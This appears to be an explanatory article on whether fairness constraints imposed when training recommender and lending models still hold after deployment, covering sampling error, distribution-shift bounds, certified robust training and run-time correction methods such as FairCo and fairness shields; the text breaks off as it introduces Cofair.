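# Whether fairness constraints set in training still hold in deployed recommender and allocation systems

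## What a fairness constraint is and what it means for one to hold

A recommender system is software that chooses which items to show a person and in what order. For example, an online bookshop uses one to pick a few titles from its catalogue and rank them for each visitor. An allocation system decides who receives a scarce good or a burden. A bank uses one when it scores loan applicants and lends to those above a cut-off. Developers commonly build both with machine learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a model until its predictions fit a set of past cases, called the training data.

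A model that fits past cases well may still approve far fewer loans for one group than for another, or rank one group's books lower. A fairness constraint limits how far a chosen measure may differ between groups. The developer sets this limit when training or optimising the model. The protected attribute is the characteristic that defines the groups, such as sex or race. The group gap is the difference between two groups on the measure at a given time, and a violation is a gap larger than the constraint allowed. The question here is whether a model that stayed within its limit in training still does so in live use, which depends largely on the measure the developer chose.

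### The measures

Write $A$ for a person's group, $Y$ for the true outcome (1 if the applicant would repay) and $\hat Y$ for the decision (1 if the bank lends). Demographic parity asks for equal rates of a given decision across groups. With a tolerance $\varepsilon$, as Barrainkua, Gordaliza and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments*, write it:

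$$|P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b)|\le\varepsilon$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.05$, approval rates may differ by at most five percentage points.

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, pressed two objections to this measure. A bank can satisfy it by lending to creditworthy people in one group and to unqualified people in the other, so long as the percentages match. And where repayment rates really do differ between groups, even a model that predicted every repayment correctly would break it. Their alternative, equal opportunity, compares only people with the good outcome:

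$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,\,Y=1)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=b,\,Y=1)$$

Among applicants who would repay, each group then has the same chance of a loan.

When the system hands out a burden, such as a fraud investigation, $\hat Y=1$ means a flag, and the worry shifts to people who have done nothing wrong. The false positive rate is the fraction of those people whom the system flags, $P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,\,Y=0)$. (Equalized odds, a stricter standard that Hardt and his co-authors also define, requires equal false positive rates on top of equal opportunity.) The false positive share, which the city of Amsterdam chose for a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, divides the same wrongly flagged people by everyone in the group:

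$$P(\hat Y=1,\,Y=0\mid A=a)=P(\hat Y=1\mid A=a,\,Y=0)\times P(Y=0\mid A=a)$$

A model can have the same false positive rate in two groups and still wrongly flag a larger share of one group than the other. Suppose the false positive rate is 10 per cent in both groups, but 90 per cent of one group and 60 per cent of the other are innocent. False positives then make up 9 per cent of the first group and 6 per cent of the second, a gap of three percentage points.

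Rankings need something else, because a recommender rarely refuses an item outright. It puts the item where few people look. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, define the exposure of item $i$ as

$$\text{Exposure}(i)=\sum_j P_{ij}\,v_j$$

where $P_{ij}$ is the probability that the system places the item at rank $j$, and $v_j$ is the attention that rank draws, which they set at $1/\log(1+j)$. A group's exposure is the average over its items. In their example a website ranks six software engineers for employers. The three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, the three women 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75, and sorting by relevance puts all the men first. By the formula, the women's average exposure is then about 45 per cent below the men's, on an average difference in relevance of 0.03. (Singh and Joachims give 30 per cent, which fits the difference between the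 two groups' shares of all exposure, about 29 percentage points.)

### The training problem, and where the constraint enters

Ordinary training looks for the parameters $\theta$ that minimise a loss $L$, roughly a count of errors. A fairness constraint adds a condition. With $m_a(\theta)$ for the value of the chosen measure in group $a$:

$$\min_\theta\; L(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |m_a(\theta)-m_b(\theta)|\le\varepsilon$$

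$L$ and $m$ are defined over the whole population, which no developer sees, so the algorithm estimates them from the training sample. *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) solves the sample version as a game between two players. One player picks the classifier with the lowest total of errors and penalties, and the other raises the penalties on the limits that classifier breaks. The game stops when neither player can gain much by changing its choice. The result is a mixture of several classifiers from which the system draws one at random for each decision, so even in training the limit applies to an average over draws.

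Developers can impose the constraint before, during or after training. Before training, they can reweight the data, giving some past cases more influence so that group and outcome are no longer correlated. During training, they can add the condition to the objective, as above, or penalise the gap. After training, they can adjust the model's output, either by setting a separate cut-off for each group, as Hardt and colleagues do, or by reordering a ranking. Singh and Joachims reorder the ranking by choosing the probabilities $P_{ij}$ that are most useful to employers while giving both groups equal average exposure. For the six engineers, this reduces usefulness by less than half a per cent. The solution is to show each employer one of two fixed orderings, chosen at random, so parity holds over many viewings but not necessarily on any single page.

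The stage at which a constraint is applied affects how well it holds. Agarwal and colleagues held back a quarter of each of four datasets for testing. On the held-back cases, reweighting often left a substantial gap, while adjusting outputs left no gap they could distinguish from zero. However, group-specific cut-offs require each person's protected attribute at the moment of decision. Wang, Thain and colleagues (2019) point out in *Practical Compositional Fairness* that a live recommender often lacks this information, which is why so much work goes into constraints that act during training.

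### Three senses of "hold"

A developer who reports that a constraint holds may mean that the gap stays within $\varepsilon$ on new cases from the same population as the training sample, or on later populations, after the world or the model has changed. The claim may also concern the outcomes people receive after a score has passed through further ranking stages, an ad auction, or an official who can overrule it. A constraint that holds in one of these senses may not hold in the others. Barrainkua and colleagues observe that most published tests address only new cases from the same population.

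Wang and colleagues illustrate the gap between scores and outcomes with a bookshop that ranks four books by multiplying two predictions: the chance that a visitor clicks, and the star rating a visitor who clicks would give.

| | Non-white author | Non-white author | White author | White author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Predicted rating | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
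| Product | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.06 |

Ranking by either prediction alone puts one book from each group in the top two and one in the bottom two. Ranking by the product puts both white authors' books on top. Each book's two scores add up to the same total, but their product is larger when the scores are closer together, and the books with lopsided scores are all by authors in the other group.

That example is a deliberately constructed worst case. Wang and colleagues also proved conditions under which fair components do combine into a fair whole (roughly, that the logarithms of the scores are distributed symmetrically). When they tested a large production recommender, repairing any single component was not enough, but repairing every component separately closed most of the gap. Their result covers ranking stages inside one company's software. An auction or a caseworker introduces other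 people's choices, which no training procedure controls.

### Failure on a fresh sample

A constraint can fail even when nothing in the world changes. If a model approves 30 per cent of each group and is measured on a sample of 10,000 people from one group and 100 from the other, the measured rate will typically be within half a percentage point of the truth for the large group but off by four or five points for the small one. Nearly all the error in the measured gap therefore comes from the small group. For this reason, *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates* (2026) uses the number of people sampled from each group, not the total, as its sample size. Under its bound, halving the error takes four times as many people per group.

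Training aggravates the problem because the algorithm searches many candidate models for one whose gap on the sample is below $\varepsilon$. Some candidates pass only because of noise in that sample, so the gap tends to look smaller in training than it really is. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (2026) gives two conditions under which a training-sample gap carries over to the population. The model must adapt only weakly to its sample, relative to the sample's size, and neither group may be vanishingly small. Agarwal and colleagues prove a similar guarantee. For most common families of model, the true gap stays within the limit plus an error that shrinks with the square root of the group's own sample size, so a group with a hundredth of the examples gets an error margin about ten times as wide.

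In *Training Well-Generalizing Classifiers for Fairness Metrics and Other Data-Dependent Constraints*, Cotter, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained constrained models on four datasets and measured the largest constraint violation on fresh cases, averaged over 100 runs.

| Dataset and task | Training cases | Violation in training | Violation on fresh cases | Fresh cases, no constraint | Fresh cases, split data |
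|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime (high-crime areas) | 1,459 | none | 0.022 | 0.300 | none |
| Business records (matching duplicates) | 11,560 | 0.026 | 0.073 | 0.278 | 0.072 |
| Adult (income above $50,000) | 32,561 | none | 0.011 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| COMPAS (reoffending) | 4,110 | none | 0.038 | 0.046 | 0.004 |

On the Communities and Crime dataset, the constraint was not strictly met, but it removed more than nine-tenths of the violation found in an unconstrained model. On the COMPAS dataset, the constraint held in training but made hardly any difference on new cases. However, Cotter and colleagues had deliberately used a larger neural network than the task needed so that it would overfit.

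The last column shows their remedy, which was to fit the model on half the training data and set the penalties on the other half. Because the penalties are only a few numbers, they can't fit much noise. The remedy reduced accuracy. On Communities and Crime, the error rate on fresh cases rose from 17.3 to 19.9 per cent. It hardly helped on the business records. In *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints* (2018), a business-matching task was again the worst of seven experiments, with violations of 0 to 0.095 in training and 0.075 to 0.19 on test data. The task had 16 regional constraints, some based on very little data. Training and test results were much closer on the paper's larger datasets.

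Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, found the same pattern in neural networks on the COMPAS data. The difference between the training gap and the test gap was widest when there were few training cases, and some fairness methods made it twice as large as training for accuracy alone did. Their theoretical bound contains the term $1/(n_0+2)+1/(n_1+2)$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are the group sizes. For a given total, this term is smallest when the groups are equal, so they drew equal numbers from each sex into every training batch. With 2,500 cases, one method's test gap fell from 0.026 to 0.003 and another's from 0.098 to 0.008, while a third method's gap barely changed.

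Reduced overfitting probably doesn't explain all of the drop from 0.098. Without balancing, that method's gap was 0.101 at 250 cases and 0.098 at 2,500, although sampling noise would have shrunk with ten times the data. Balancing seems to have also changed what the method achieved in training. Even with equal sample sizes, limited data can add more prediction error for one group than for the other. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2025) shows this for a predictor that both groups share, because the added error also depends on how each group's characteristics are spread.

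### What changes after deployment

More data from the old population does not help once the population changes. A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Barrainkua and colleagues classify shifts by which part of the data changes. For a model that has not been changed since training, each type of shift in its pure form can affect some fairness measures but not others. The last two columns of the table below follow from the definitions.

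| What changes | Usual name | Example | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Covariate shift | A downturn lowers applicants' incomes | Can break | Can break |
| Outcome rates | Label shift | A disease is rarer in a new region | Can break | Holds |
| The relation between inputs and outcomes | Concept shift | Patients with the same symptoms now recover faster | Holds | Can break |
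| Group make-up | Demographic shift | More of the applicants are women | Holds | Holds |

Under label shift, for instance, the people in a group who would repay look the same as before, so the model approves the same fraction of them. But they make up a larger or smaller share of the group, so the group's overall approval rate changes. Under concept shift, the applicants look the same and get the same decisions, but different people among them would repay.

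The bottom row is open to some doubt because, in practice, the make-up of a population seldom changes on its own. Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, prove that a fixed model's gap cannot change unless something changes within the groups, using measures that ignore group size. But Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues (2022), in *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor*, which describes Amazon's service for monitoring deployed models, give the example of a home-loan model that starts out unbiased and becomes biased when the mix of buyers changes, because the new buyers include populations absent from the training data. Make-up and inputs change together in that example, and Barrainkua and colleagues think most real shifts combine changes in this way. Retraining on the new mix also produces a new model, to which the table no longer applies.

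A deployed system can also cause the shift. Chen and colleagues mention loan applicants who alter their applications to suit the lender's model, or who stop applying. The lender's records change too, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. A feedback loop occurs when a system's decisions shape the data that developers next use to train or evaluate it, and it can produce any of the shifts in the table.

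Researchers draw three conclusions. Some think a constraint can survive deployment if developers train for the changes they expect, and Chen and colleagues bound how far a gap can grow when those changes stay within known limits. Others hold that no constraint set in advance is enough, so the operator must keep measuring the gap and correcting decisions while the system runs. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* (2026) describes one such method, which updates a penalty as batches of cases arrive. A small batch may break the limit, but the average violation settles at no more than $\varepsilon$. A third group argues that the trained constraint is often the wrong thing to preserve, because the measure may be a poor guide to how people fare, or because a system can close a gap by levelling down, which makes the better-off group worse off and helps no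 one.

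## The view that a constraint can be made to survive deployment

An operator often has less information after release than the developer had before it, because outcomes take months or years to come in and records of people's groups may be missing. A gap between groups also shows up only after the system has made many decisions, some of them hard to undo. A test that blocks an unfair model before release protects even the earliest applicants.

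Proponents of this view claim that the gap will stay below a stated number if the live population differs from the training population only in a stated way and by no more than a stated amount. None of them claims that a constraint survives every change. Chen and colleagues compare stating such a bound to reporting the uncertainty of a measurement, and think every fairness guarantee should include one.

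### How much a limited shift can widen a gap

Suppose a bank's model approves 80 per cent of applicants in one stratum of the population and 20 per cent in another. Men and women both start out split evenly between the strata, so the model approves half of each group and demographic parity holds exactly. Then the women's split moves to 30/70. The model is the same as before, but the share of women it approves is now

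$$0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38$$

The men's rate is still 50 per cent. The 12-point gap is the 60-point difference in approval between the strata times the 0.2 fall in the share of women in the favoured stratum.

Chen and colleagues turned this kind of arithmetic into a general bound. They assume a fixed model and, for each group, a limit on how far its population may move. They then calculate the gap for the worst population within those limits, without modeling how the populations move.

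The bound is simplest under label shift, when only the share of each group who would repay changes. The two strata in the example are then the repayers and the defaulters. Let $B_g$ be the largest change in group $g$'s repayment share, $t_g$ the fraction of its repayers whom the model approves, and $f_g$ the fraction of its defaulters whom it approves. For two groups, the demographic parity gap $\Delta$ satisfies

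$$\Delta_{\text{live}}\le\Delta_{\text{train}}+B_a\,|t_a-f_a|+B_b\,|t_b-f_b|$$

If only the women move, this gives $0+0.2\times0.6=0.12$, the gap in the example. If both groups may move by 0.2, the bound doubles to 24 points. The gap reaches that size when the groups move in opposite directions. When they move together, the gap stays at zero but the bound is still 24 points, because the formula does not account for direction.

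The difference $t_g-f_g$ also measures how well the model distinguishes repayers from defaulters. A model that approved people at random would have a difference of zero, and no change in repayment would affect its approval rates. A perfect model would have a difference of 1, and the same shift among the women would open a gap of 20 points. Under this kind of shift, a more accurate model therefore departs further from demographic parity.

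The strata might instead be visible characteristics, such as steady and casual work. If people with given characteristics repay as often as before, the change is a covariate shift, and a different bound applies. Let $r_g$ be the group's approval rate in training, and let the weight $w_g$ be the factor by which applicants of a given kind have become more or less common in the group:

$$\Delta_{\text{live}}\le\Delta_{\text{train}}+\sum_g\sqrt{r_g(1-r_g)\,\mathrm{Var}(w_g)}$$

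In the example, women in steady work have a weight of 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 and women in casual work a weight of 1.4, so the variance is 0.16. The bound is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.16}=0.20$, or 20 points, against a true gap of 12. The formula accounts for how far the population moved and how many people the model approves, but not for whether the model favoured the applicants who became rarer. A model that approved every steady worker and no casual worker would also start at 50 per cent, and its gap would reach the full 20 points.

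Error-rate measures do not change under label shift, which leaves $t_g$ and $f_g$ unchanged, but they can change under covariate shift. For equal opportunity, Chen and colleagues find the lowest and highest approval rates possible for each group's repayers under the permitted shift, then take the largest difference between one group's lowest rate and the other's highest. If the women's rate could be between 0.70 and 0.80 and the men's between 0.72 and 0.85, the gap could reach 15 percentage points.

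Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, proved a sharper result for demographic parity. When repayment shares change, parity cannot hold both before and after unless the model is no better than chance or the two groups' changes are in one precise ratio. If $t-f$ is 0.6 in one group and 0.3 in the other, the second group's repayment share has to change by exactly twice as much as the first's, in the same direction, which would be a coincidence. A developer who expects repayment to change therefore gains more from choosing an error-rate measure than from refining how the model is trained for parity. Amsterdam's false positive share is not protected against such changes, since it depends on how many people in each group are innocent.

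### The test on census data

Chen and colleagues compared their bounds with real changes in the American Community Survey, using about 1.6 million records from all fifty US states between 2014 and 2018. Their models used ten characteristics to predict whether a person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year. Each model had separate cut-offs for women and men, and the researchers tried a wide range of both. They applied models trained on a state's 2014 data to the same state's 2018 data.

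To choose a bound, they first measured what had changed. Within states over time, the change was mostly in the outcome, income, which scored 0.1 on their measure of divergence, while every characteristic scored below 0.01. They therefore used the label-shift bound, which exceeded the actual rise in the demographic parity gap but was within the same order of magnitude. The pattern reversed between states in a single year, with race scoring 0.255 and income only 0.00013. There, the covariate-shift bound for demographic parity was useful only at some of the cut-offs.

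This test is better than most because it covers four years of real change. However, the classifiers were hypothetical, and Chen and colleagues had not trained them under a fairness constraint, so the test supports the bound but does not show how a constrained model would have performed. A bound of "the same order of magnitude" could also be several times the true figure, which is of little help to a developer with a limit of five points.

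### Shifty

A bound applies to an existing model. Giguere, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift*, instead put the check inside the training procedure, so their algorithms, called Shifty, can finish without returning a model.

Shifty deals with demographic shift, a change in the shares of different groups. Such a change can open a gap between the groups that the constraint compares, but only if it alters the shares of other groups that cut across them. For example, a lender that has to treat men and women alike might stop doing so when it starts to receive more rural applicants.

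The procedure, which Barrainkua and colleagues also describe, runs as follows:

1. The developer sets the fairness limit, a confidence level (say 95 per cent) and the demographic shares to expect in live use, either as exact figures or as ranges.
2. The algorithm splits the training data in two and searches one part for a candidate model that predicts well and seems fair.
3. On the other part, it computes a high-confidence upper limit on the gap that the candidate would have under the new shares. Cases from growing groups count for more, and the calculation includes a margin for sampling error. If the developer gave ranges, the limit has to cover the worst mix within them.
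4. If this upper limit is within the fairness limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

For example, a fairness constraint might limit the gap in approval rates between men and women to five percentage points. A candidate model has a gap of 1 point among urban applicants and 9 points among rural ones, and the rural share is the same for both sexes. If 20 per cent of applicants are rural, the overall gap is 2.6 points. The test adds a margin of one point for sampling error. If the developer expects a rural share between 20 and 30 per cent, the worst-case gap is 3.4 points, or 4.4 with the margin, and the candidate passes. If the range extends to 40 per cent, the worst case with the margin is 5.2 points, so the candidate fails and the developer gets no model.

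The split guards against overfitting, as it did for Cotter and colleagues, because Shifty runs its test on cases not used in the search. The guarantee covers the procedure as a whole, so if the developer repeated it many times on fresh training data, at least 95 per cent of the runs would return either a model inside the limit or no model. An algorithm that never returned a model would meet that standard too, so it also matters how often Shifty returns models and how accurate those models are.

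Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on US census records and Brazilian student records, with known and unknown shifts. They published the results only as graphs, so the numbers come mostly from two teams that reran the experiments. *[Re] Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift* (Buchner, Schutte and colleagues, 2023) took 80 hours of computing and produced results that were close to the originals and supported the fairness guarantee. Buchner and colleagues could not confirm that Shifty loses no accuracy when it has enough data. They also found it hard to compare Shifty with its competitors, because the original experiments had used different optimisation methods for each. Shifty searches by trying many sets of parameters without calculating gradients, which takes more time and data than ordinary training.

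In *[¬Re] A Reproducibility Case Study of "Fairness Guarantees under Demographic Shift"*, Agafonov, Matthijsse and colleagues (2023) added a diabetes dataset and a neural network. In their runs, Shifty never returned an unfair model, and it was about 3 per cent less accurate than the other fairness algorithms. They found too little evidence for the further claim that more training data keeps Shifty from returning "no solution found".

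Unlike the census test, these experiments involve models trained under a constraint. But the datasets are fixed archives, so the experimenters had to create the shifts themselves, and they created the kind that Shifty assumes. The results are good evidence that the statistical test works when its assumption is true, but they don't show whether a lender's next thousand applicants will satisfy it.

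### Training for the worst nearby population

Shifty needs to know which groups might grow or shrink. Distributionally robust training replaces that list with a distance. Ordinary constrained training limits the gap on the training sample, whereas the robust version limits it on every population within a distance $\delta$ of the sample. Ehyaei, Farnadi and Samadi (2025), in *From Fragile to Certified*, set out the problem, which in the notation used here is

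$$\min_\theta\ \max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\delta} L_Q(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\max_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P)\le\delta}|m_a(\theta;Q)-m_b(\theta;Q)|\le\varepsilon$$

Here $\hat P$ is the training sample, $Q$ is a possible live population, and $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, roughly the average distance the cases in one population would have to move to match the other.

There are infinitely many such populations, but the worst one is fairly easy to find. A decision changes only when a case crosses the model's cut-off, so moving cases that already lie close to it widens the gap with the least shift. Moving a member of a small group widens the gap more, because each member counts for more of that group's rate. Ehyaei and colleagues' algorithm measures every case's distance from the cut-off, ranks the cases by how much moving each one widens the gap per unit of shift, and moves them in that order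 until it has used up the allowed shift.

They also give a simpler and more cautious condition, for when no single case may move further than $\delta$. For demographic parity it is

$$|\text{gap}|+\frac{P(\text{a case lies within }\delta\text{ of the cut-off})}{\text{population share of the smaller group}}\le\varepsilon$$

Suppose 1 per cent of cases lie that close. The second term is 2 points if the groups are equal in size, and 10 points if the smaller group is a tenth of the population. With a five-point limit, a model in the second case would fail this condition even if its measured gap were zero. The problem is worse for equal opportunity, because the denominator is the share of people who both belong to the smaller group and would repay.

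The gap can grow less if few people have scores near the model's cut-off. When Ehyaei and colleagues use squared distance, halving a small $\delta$ cuts the possible growth of the gap to about a quarter if no scores lie near the cut-off, but only to about 63 per cent if many scores lie right next to it. They also prove that, for any limit, some model satisfies the robust constraint without giving everyone the same decision. This is a weak guarantee, since such a model might still predict badly.

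In their main test, Ehyaei and colleagues trained 10,000 models, each on 1,000 applications for home-equity credit, and set $\delta$ at 0.01. The worst-case figure was usually higher than the model's true gap, as it should be. However, they measured the true gap on the full dataset from which they had drawn each sample. The experiment therefore shows protection against an unlucky sample, but it didn't test the models on a later population.

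Some methods aim for the same robustness without a certificate. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes one that trains an image model to give consistent predictions for faces when conditions such as lighting change, and to be similarly consistent for each demographic group. This gives the developer a reason to expect fairness to carry over to a new set of photographs, but doesn't quantify how well it will.

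### What someone has to know in advance

All of the formal guarantees hold something fixed, and someone has to choose what.

| Guarantee | What may change | What must stay the same | What someone must supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, label shift | The share of each group who would repay | What repayers and defaulters in each group look like | The largest change in that share |
| Chen and colleagues, covariate shift | The mix of characteristics in each group | How often people with given characteristics repay | A limit on the variance of the weights |
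| Shifty | The shares of chosen demographic groups | Everything within those groups | The new shares, or ranges for them |
| Ehyaei and colleagues | The characteristics of people in each group with each outcome | The number of people with each combination of group and outcome | The distance $\delta$ |

A guarantee that holds under one kind of change can fail under another. Ehyaei and colleagues treat a person whose outcome has changed as infinitely far from the original, so their certificate doesn't cover the bank example, with repayers and defaulters as the strata, however large $\delta$ is. The repair also depends on the kind of change. According to *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026), a change in group shares calls for reweighting by group, while a change in outcome rates would call for reweighting by outcome. When both of Chen and colleagues' shifts happen together,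 a developer can't simply add the two bounds, because the second bound would have to start from an intermediate population that nobody has observed.

Concept shift, a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes, is the hardest case because it cannot be detected from the applications alone. *Available Guardrails* (2026) reports figures for accuracy certificates in models that answer only when they are likely to be right. When irrelevant queries rose to 30 per cent of the total, precision fell to 0.753. Reweighting by the exact new mix brought it back to 0.935, though the model then answered fewer than half of the queries. Under a concept shift of 5 per cent, reweighting by inputs did not help. Recalibrating on freshly labelled cases restored precision to 0.913 but roughly halved the number of answers, and under a 10 per cent shift the recalibrated model answered no queries.

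One reply is that a developer doesn't have to predict the shift, and can instead use the bound to work out how much shift the guarantee can tolerate. Suppose the limit on the gap is five points, the trained gap is two, and $t-f$ is 0.6 in both groups. That leaves three points to spare, and 0.03/0.6 = 0.05, so under label shift the guarantee lasts until the changes in the two groups' repayment shares add up to five points. This gives the certificate an expiry condition, which seems to me the most useful result of this work.

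Someone still has to monitor the repayment shares, and repayment data arrive late. Asiaee and Aryan show that, under label shift, the shares can be estimated from approval rates instead. In the bank example, the model approves 80 per cent of repayers and 20 per cent of defaulters. If its approval rate for women drops to 38 per cent, their repayment share must be (0.38 − 0.20)/(0.80 − 0.20) = 0.30. This is the correct share, and the bank can calculate it without waiting for repayments. The calculation works only if the change is label shift. A change in the kinds of women who apply could also produce a 38 per cent approval rate, and the bank would then infer the wrong share.

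The objection that the bounds are loose is harder to answer. A loose bound can lead a developer to reject a sound model, though never to accept an unsound one. A bank that rejects a new model keeps using its old one, or its loan officers, and perhaps nobody has certified those. More information can tighten the result. Asiaee and Aryan give an exact expression for the new gap that includes the direction in which each group's repayment rate changes. A bank that expects repayment to fall among both men and women can therefore rule out the 24-point case, in which the two rates move in opposite directions. Small groups have no comparable remedy, because the penalty in the robust condition comes from their size.

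The system may also cause the shift itself, for instance when applicants learn to write what the model rewards and their characteristics no longer predict repayment as they did before. Chen and colleagues' general bound still applies, because it depends on the size of the shift, whatever its cause, but using it then requires assuming a limit on how far people will adapt.

For developers committed to demographic parity, Asiaee and Aryan propose estimating each group's new repayment share from unlabelled live applications, correcting the model's scores and resetting each group's cut-off. In their experiments, on synthetic and partly synthetic data, this restored parity with little loss of usefulness. The method requires the operator to know each applicant's group and to change the decision rule after release, which lends considerable support to the view that the constraint should be enforced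 during operation.

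## The view that fairness must be enforced again while the system runs

Asiaee and Aryan propose resetting each group's cut-off after release, which works only if the bank has correctly identified what changed. Run-time enforcement is meant to work without that diagnosis. The operator measures the group gap as decisions accumulate and adjusts later decisions to shrink it.

The main argument for enforcing fairness while the system runs is that nobody can list in advance every way a population might change, but an operator can measure a fairness gap that has already opened without knowing its cause. A constraint set in training also limits only an average, and a particular run of decisions can stray from that average by chance. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Energy Shields for Fairness*, use the example of a platform that shows each visitor an advertisement from one of two companies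 that have bid the same amount. If the platform chooses by a fair coin toss, there is still about a 26 per cent chance that one company gets more than 60 per cent of the first 20 visitors. Unlike a fixed rule, a system that counts how many visitors each company has received can correct this imbalance.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, add that a one-off correction leaves any feedback loop in place, so the gap may return. They also point out that fairness over a month is a looser requirement than fairness in every list. For example, a news site that needs to give its sports writers more exposure can wait until the weekend, when more readers want sport.

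### A feedback controller for rankings

Morik, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Controlling Fairness and Bias in Dynamic Learning-to-Rank*, designed a controller called FairCo for rankings that learn from clicks.

FairCo first estimates each item's relevance, the fraction of users who would want it. Raw clicks are a poor guide because users are more likely to see, and therefore click on, items near the top. FairCo corrects for this by dividing each click by the probability that a user looks at the position where the item appeared. If half of users look at the third position and 20 out of 100 click on the item there, its estimated relevance is 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. In a simulation, the error in estimates from raw clicks levelled off at around 0.25, while the error in the corrected estimates approached zero.

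The controller then compares each group's exposure with its merit, which is the average relevance of its items. After $\tau$ rankings, the gap between groups $G_i$ and $G_j$ is

$$D_\tau(G_i,G_j)=\frac{\text{average exposure of }G_i}{\text{merit of }G_i}-\frac{\text{average exposure of }G_j}{\text{merit of }G_j}$$

Finally, it sorts the items by relevance plus a bonus. For an item $d$ in group $G$, the score in round $\tau$ is

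$$\hat R(d)+\lambda\,(\tau-1)\,\max_i D_{\tau-1}(G_i,G)$$

Multiplying the average gap by $\tau-1$ gives the group's accumulated shortfall. The best-served group has no shortfall, so it gets no bonus. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly the controller reacts.

Suppose two groups have one article each. Article A has a relevance of 0.6 and article B 0.5. The first position gives an exposure of 1 and the second 0.63, and $\lambda$ is 0.2. In the first round A is on top, so it gets 1/0.6 = 1.67 units of exposure per unit of relevance, while B gets 0.63/0.5 = 1.26. B's shortfall is 0.40.

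| Round | A's score | B's score | On top | B's total shortfall afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | A | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.58 | A | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.81 = 0.66 | B | −0.14 |

The bonus in the second round is too small to change the order, but by the third it has grown enough to put B first. The average gap falls from 0.40 to 0.05, and A, now slightly behind, returns to the top in the fourth round.

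Morik and colleagues prove that the average gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\tau$, however unfair the rankings were before the controller started. Relevance never exceeds 1, so once a group's bonus passes 1, all its items rank above those of the best-served group. With two groups, the shortfall therefore can't grow much beyond $1/\lambda$. At their usual setting of $\lambda = 0.01$, this limit is about 100, so a controller that starts with no shortfall has an average gap of at most about 0.01 after 10,000 rankings. Part of this decline comes from averaging the same shortfall over more rankings, which doesn't help an author who left the site early.

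The proof assumes that the merit estimates have settled and that ranking a group higher can correct its gap. If A's relevance were 0.9, B would get more exposure per unit of relevance than A even from second place (1.26 against 1.11), so no ordering could close the gap.

Morik and colleagues tested FairCo on simulated readers of left- and right-leaning news articles, and on simulated viewers built from real film ratings, with films grouped by five studios. It greatly reduced the gap while slightly reducing ranking quality. In one news test, the first readers were all right-leaning, which gave right-leaning articles an early advantage. FairCo was the only method tested that kept unfairness low however long that advantage lasted. None of the tests involved live users, whereas Meta's Variance Reduction System adjusts the delivery of real housing advertisements.

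### Overriding yes-or-no decisions

A run-time method for a bank's loan decisions has to override some of them, because they can't be reordered like a list. *Fairness Shields* (Cano, Henzinger and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that receives each applicant's group and the classifier's recommendation, then makes the final decision. It looks for the least disruptive set of overrides that will keep the gap between groups within the limit after a fixed number of decisions.

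To find the smallest set of decisions to override, the shield needs a forecast of who will apply. If the forecast is wrong, the bank overrides more decisions than necessary, but the gap still ends within the limit. This is an advantage over the certificates in the previous section, which no longer hold when their assumptions fail. When the limit applies at the end of every period, the guarantee also requires that each period contain enough people from each group.

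The 2026 design, called an energy shield, intervenes with a probability that rises as the gap widens. In the advertising example, one version replaces a company's next advertisement with probability $4(x-0.5)^2$ when that company's share of visitors so far, $x$, is above one half. The probability is 4 per cent at a 60 per cent share and 16 per cent at a 70 per cent share.

Cano and colleagues prove that an energy shield keeps the long-run share within a fixed range even if the platform's own choices change in ways the operator has not forecast. For the version above, their formula gives a range of 25 to 75 per cent. A much steeper version that they also tested narrows this to about 43 to 57 per cent, but it intervenes heavily, replacing 72 per cent of the leading company's advertisements once its share reaches 60 per cent.

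They also tested shields on classifiers for income, credit and reoffending, drawing 500 people for each test from standard datasets. The energy shield brought the average demographic parity gap to 0.026 by overriding about 25 decisions. An earlier design, the dynamic shield, overrode about six and left a gap of 0.072, which was within its looser limit.

Training some of these classifiers with a fairness penalty reduced how many decisions the shield had to change, but did not remove the need for a shield. With the dynamic shield, the average number of overrides was 8.9 for classifiers trained only for accuracy and 4.7 or 4.0 for those trained for fairness, depending on the penalty. With the energy shield, which aims for a smaller gap, the average fell only from 26.4 to about 24. These tests used simulated streams of people drawn from fixed datasets, with no change in the population.

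### Cofair

An operator who wants a stricter fairness limit after release usually has to retrain the model. *Post-Training Fairness Control* (Chen, Chen and Zhao, 2026) presents Cofair, a recommender method that trains once and then lets the operator choose among five fairness levels.

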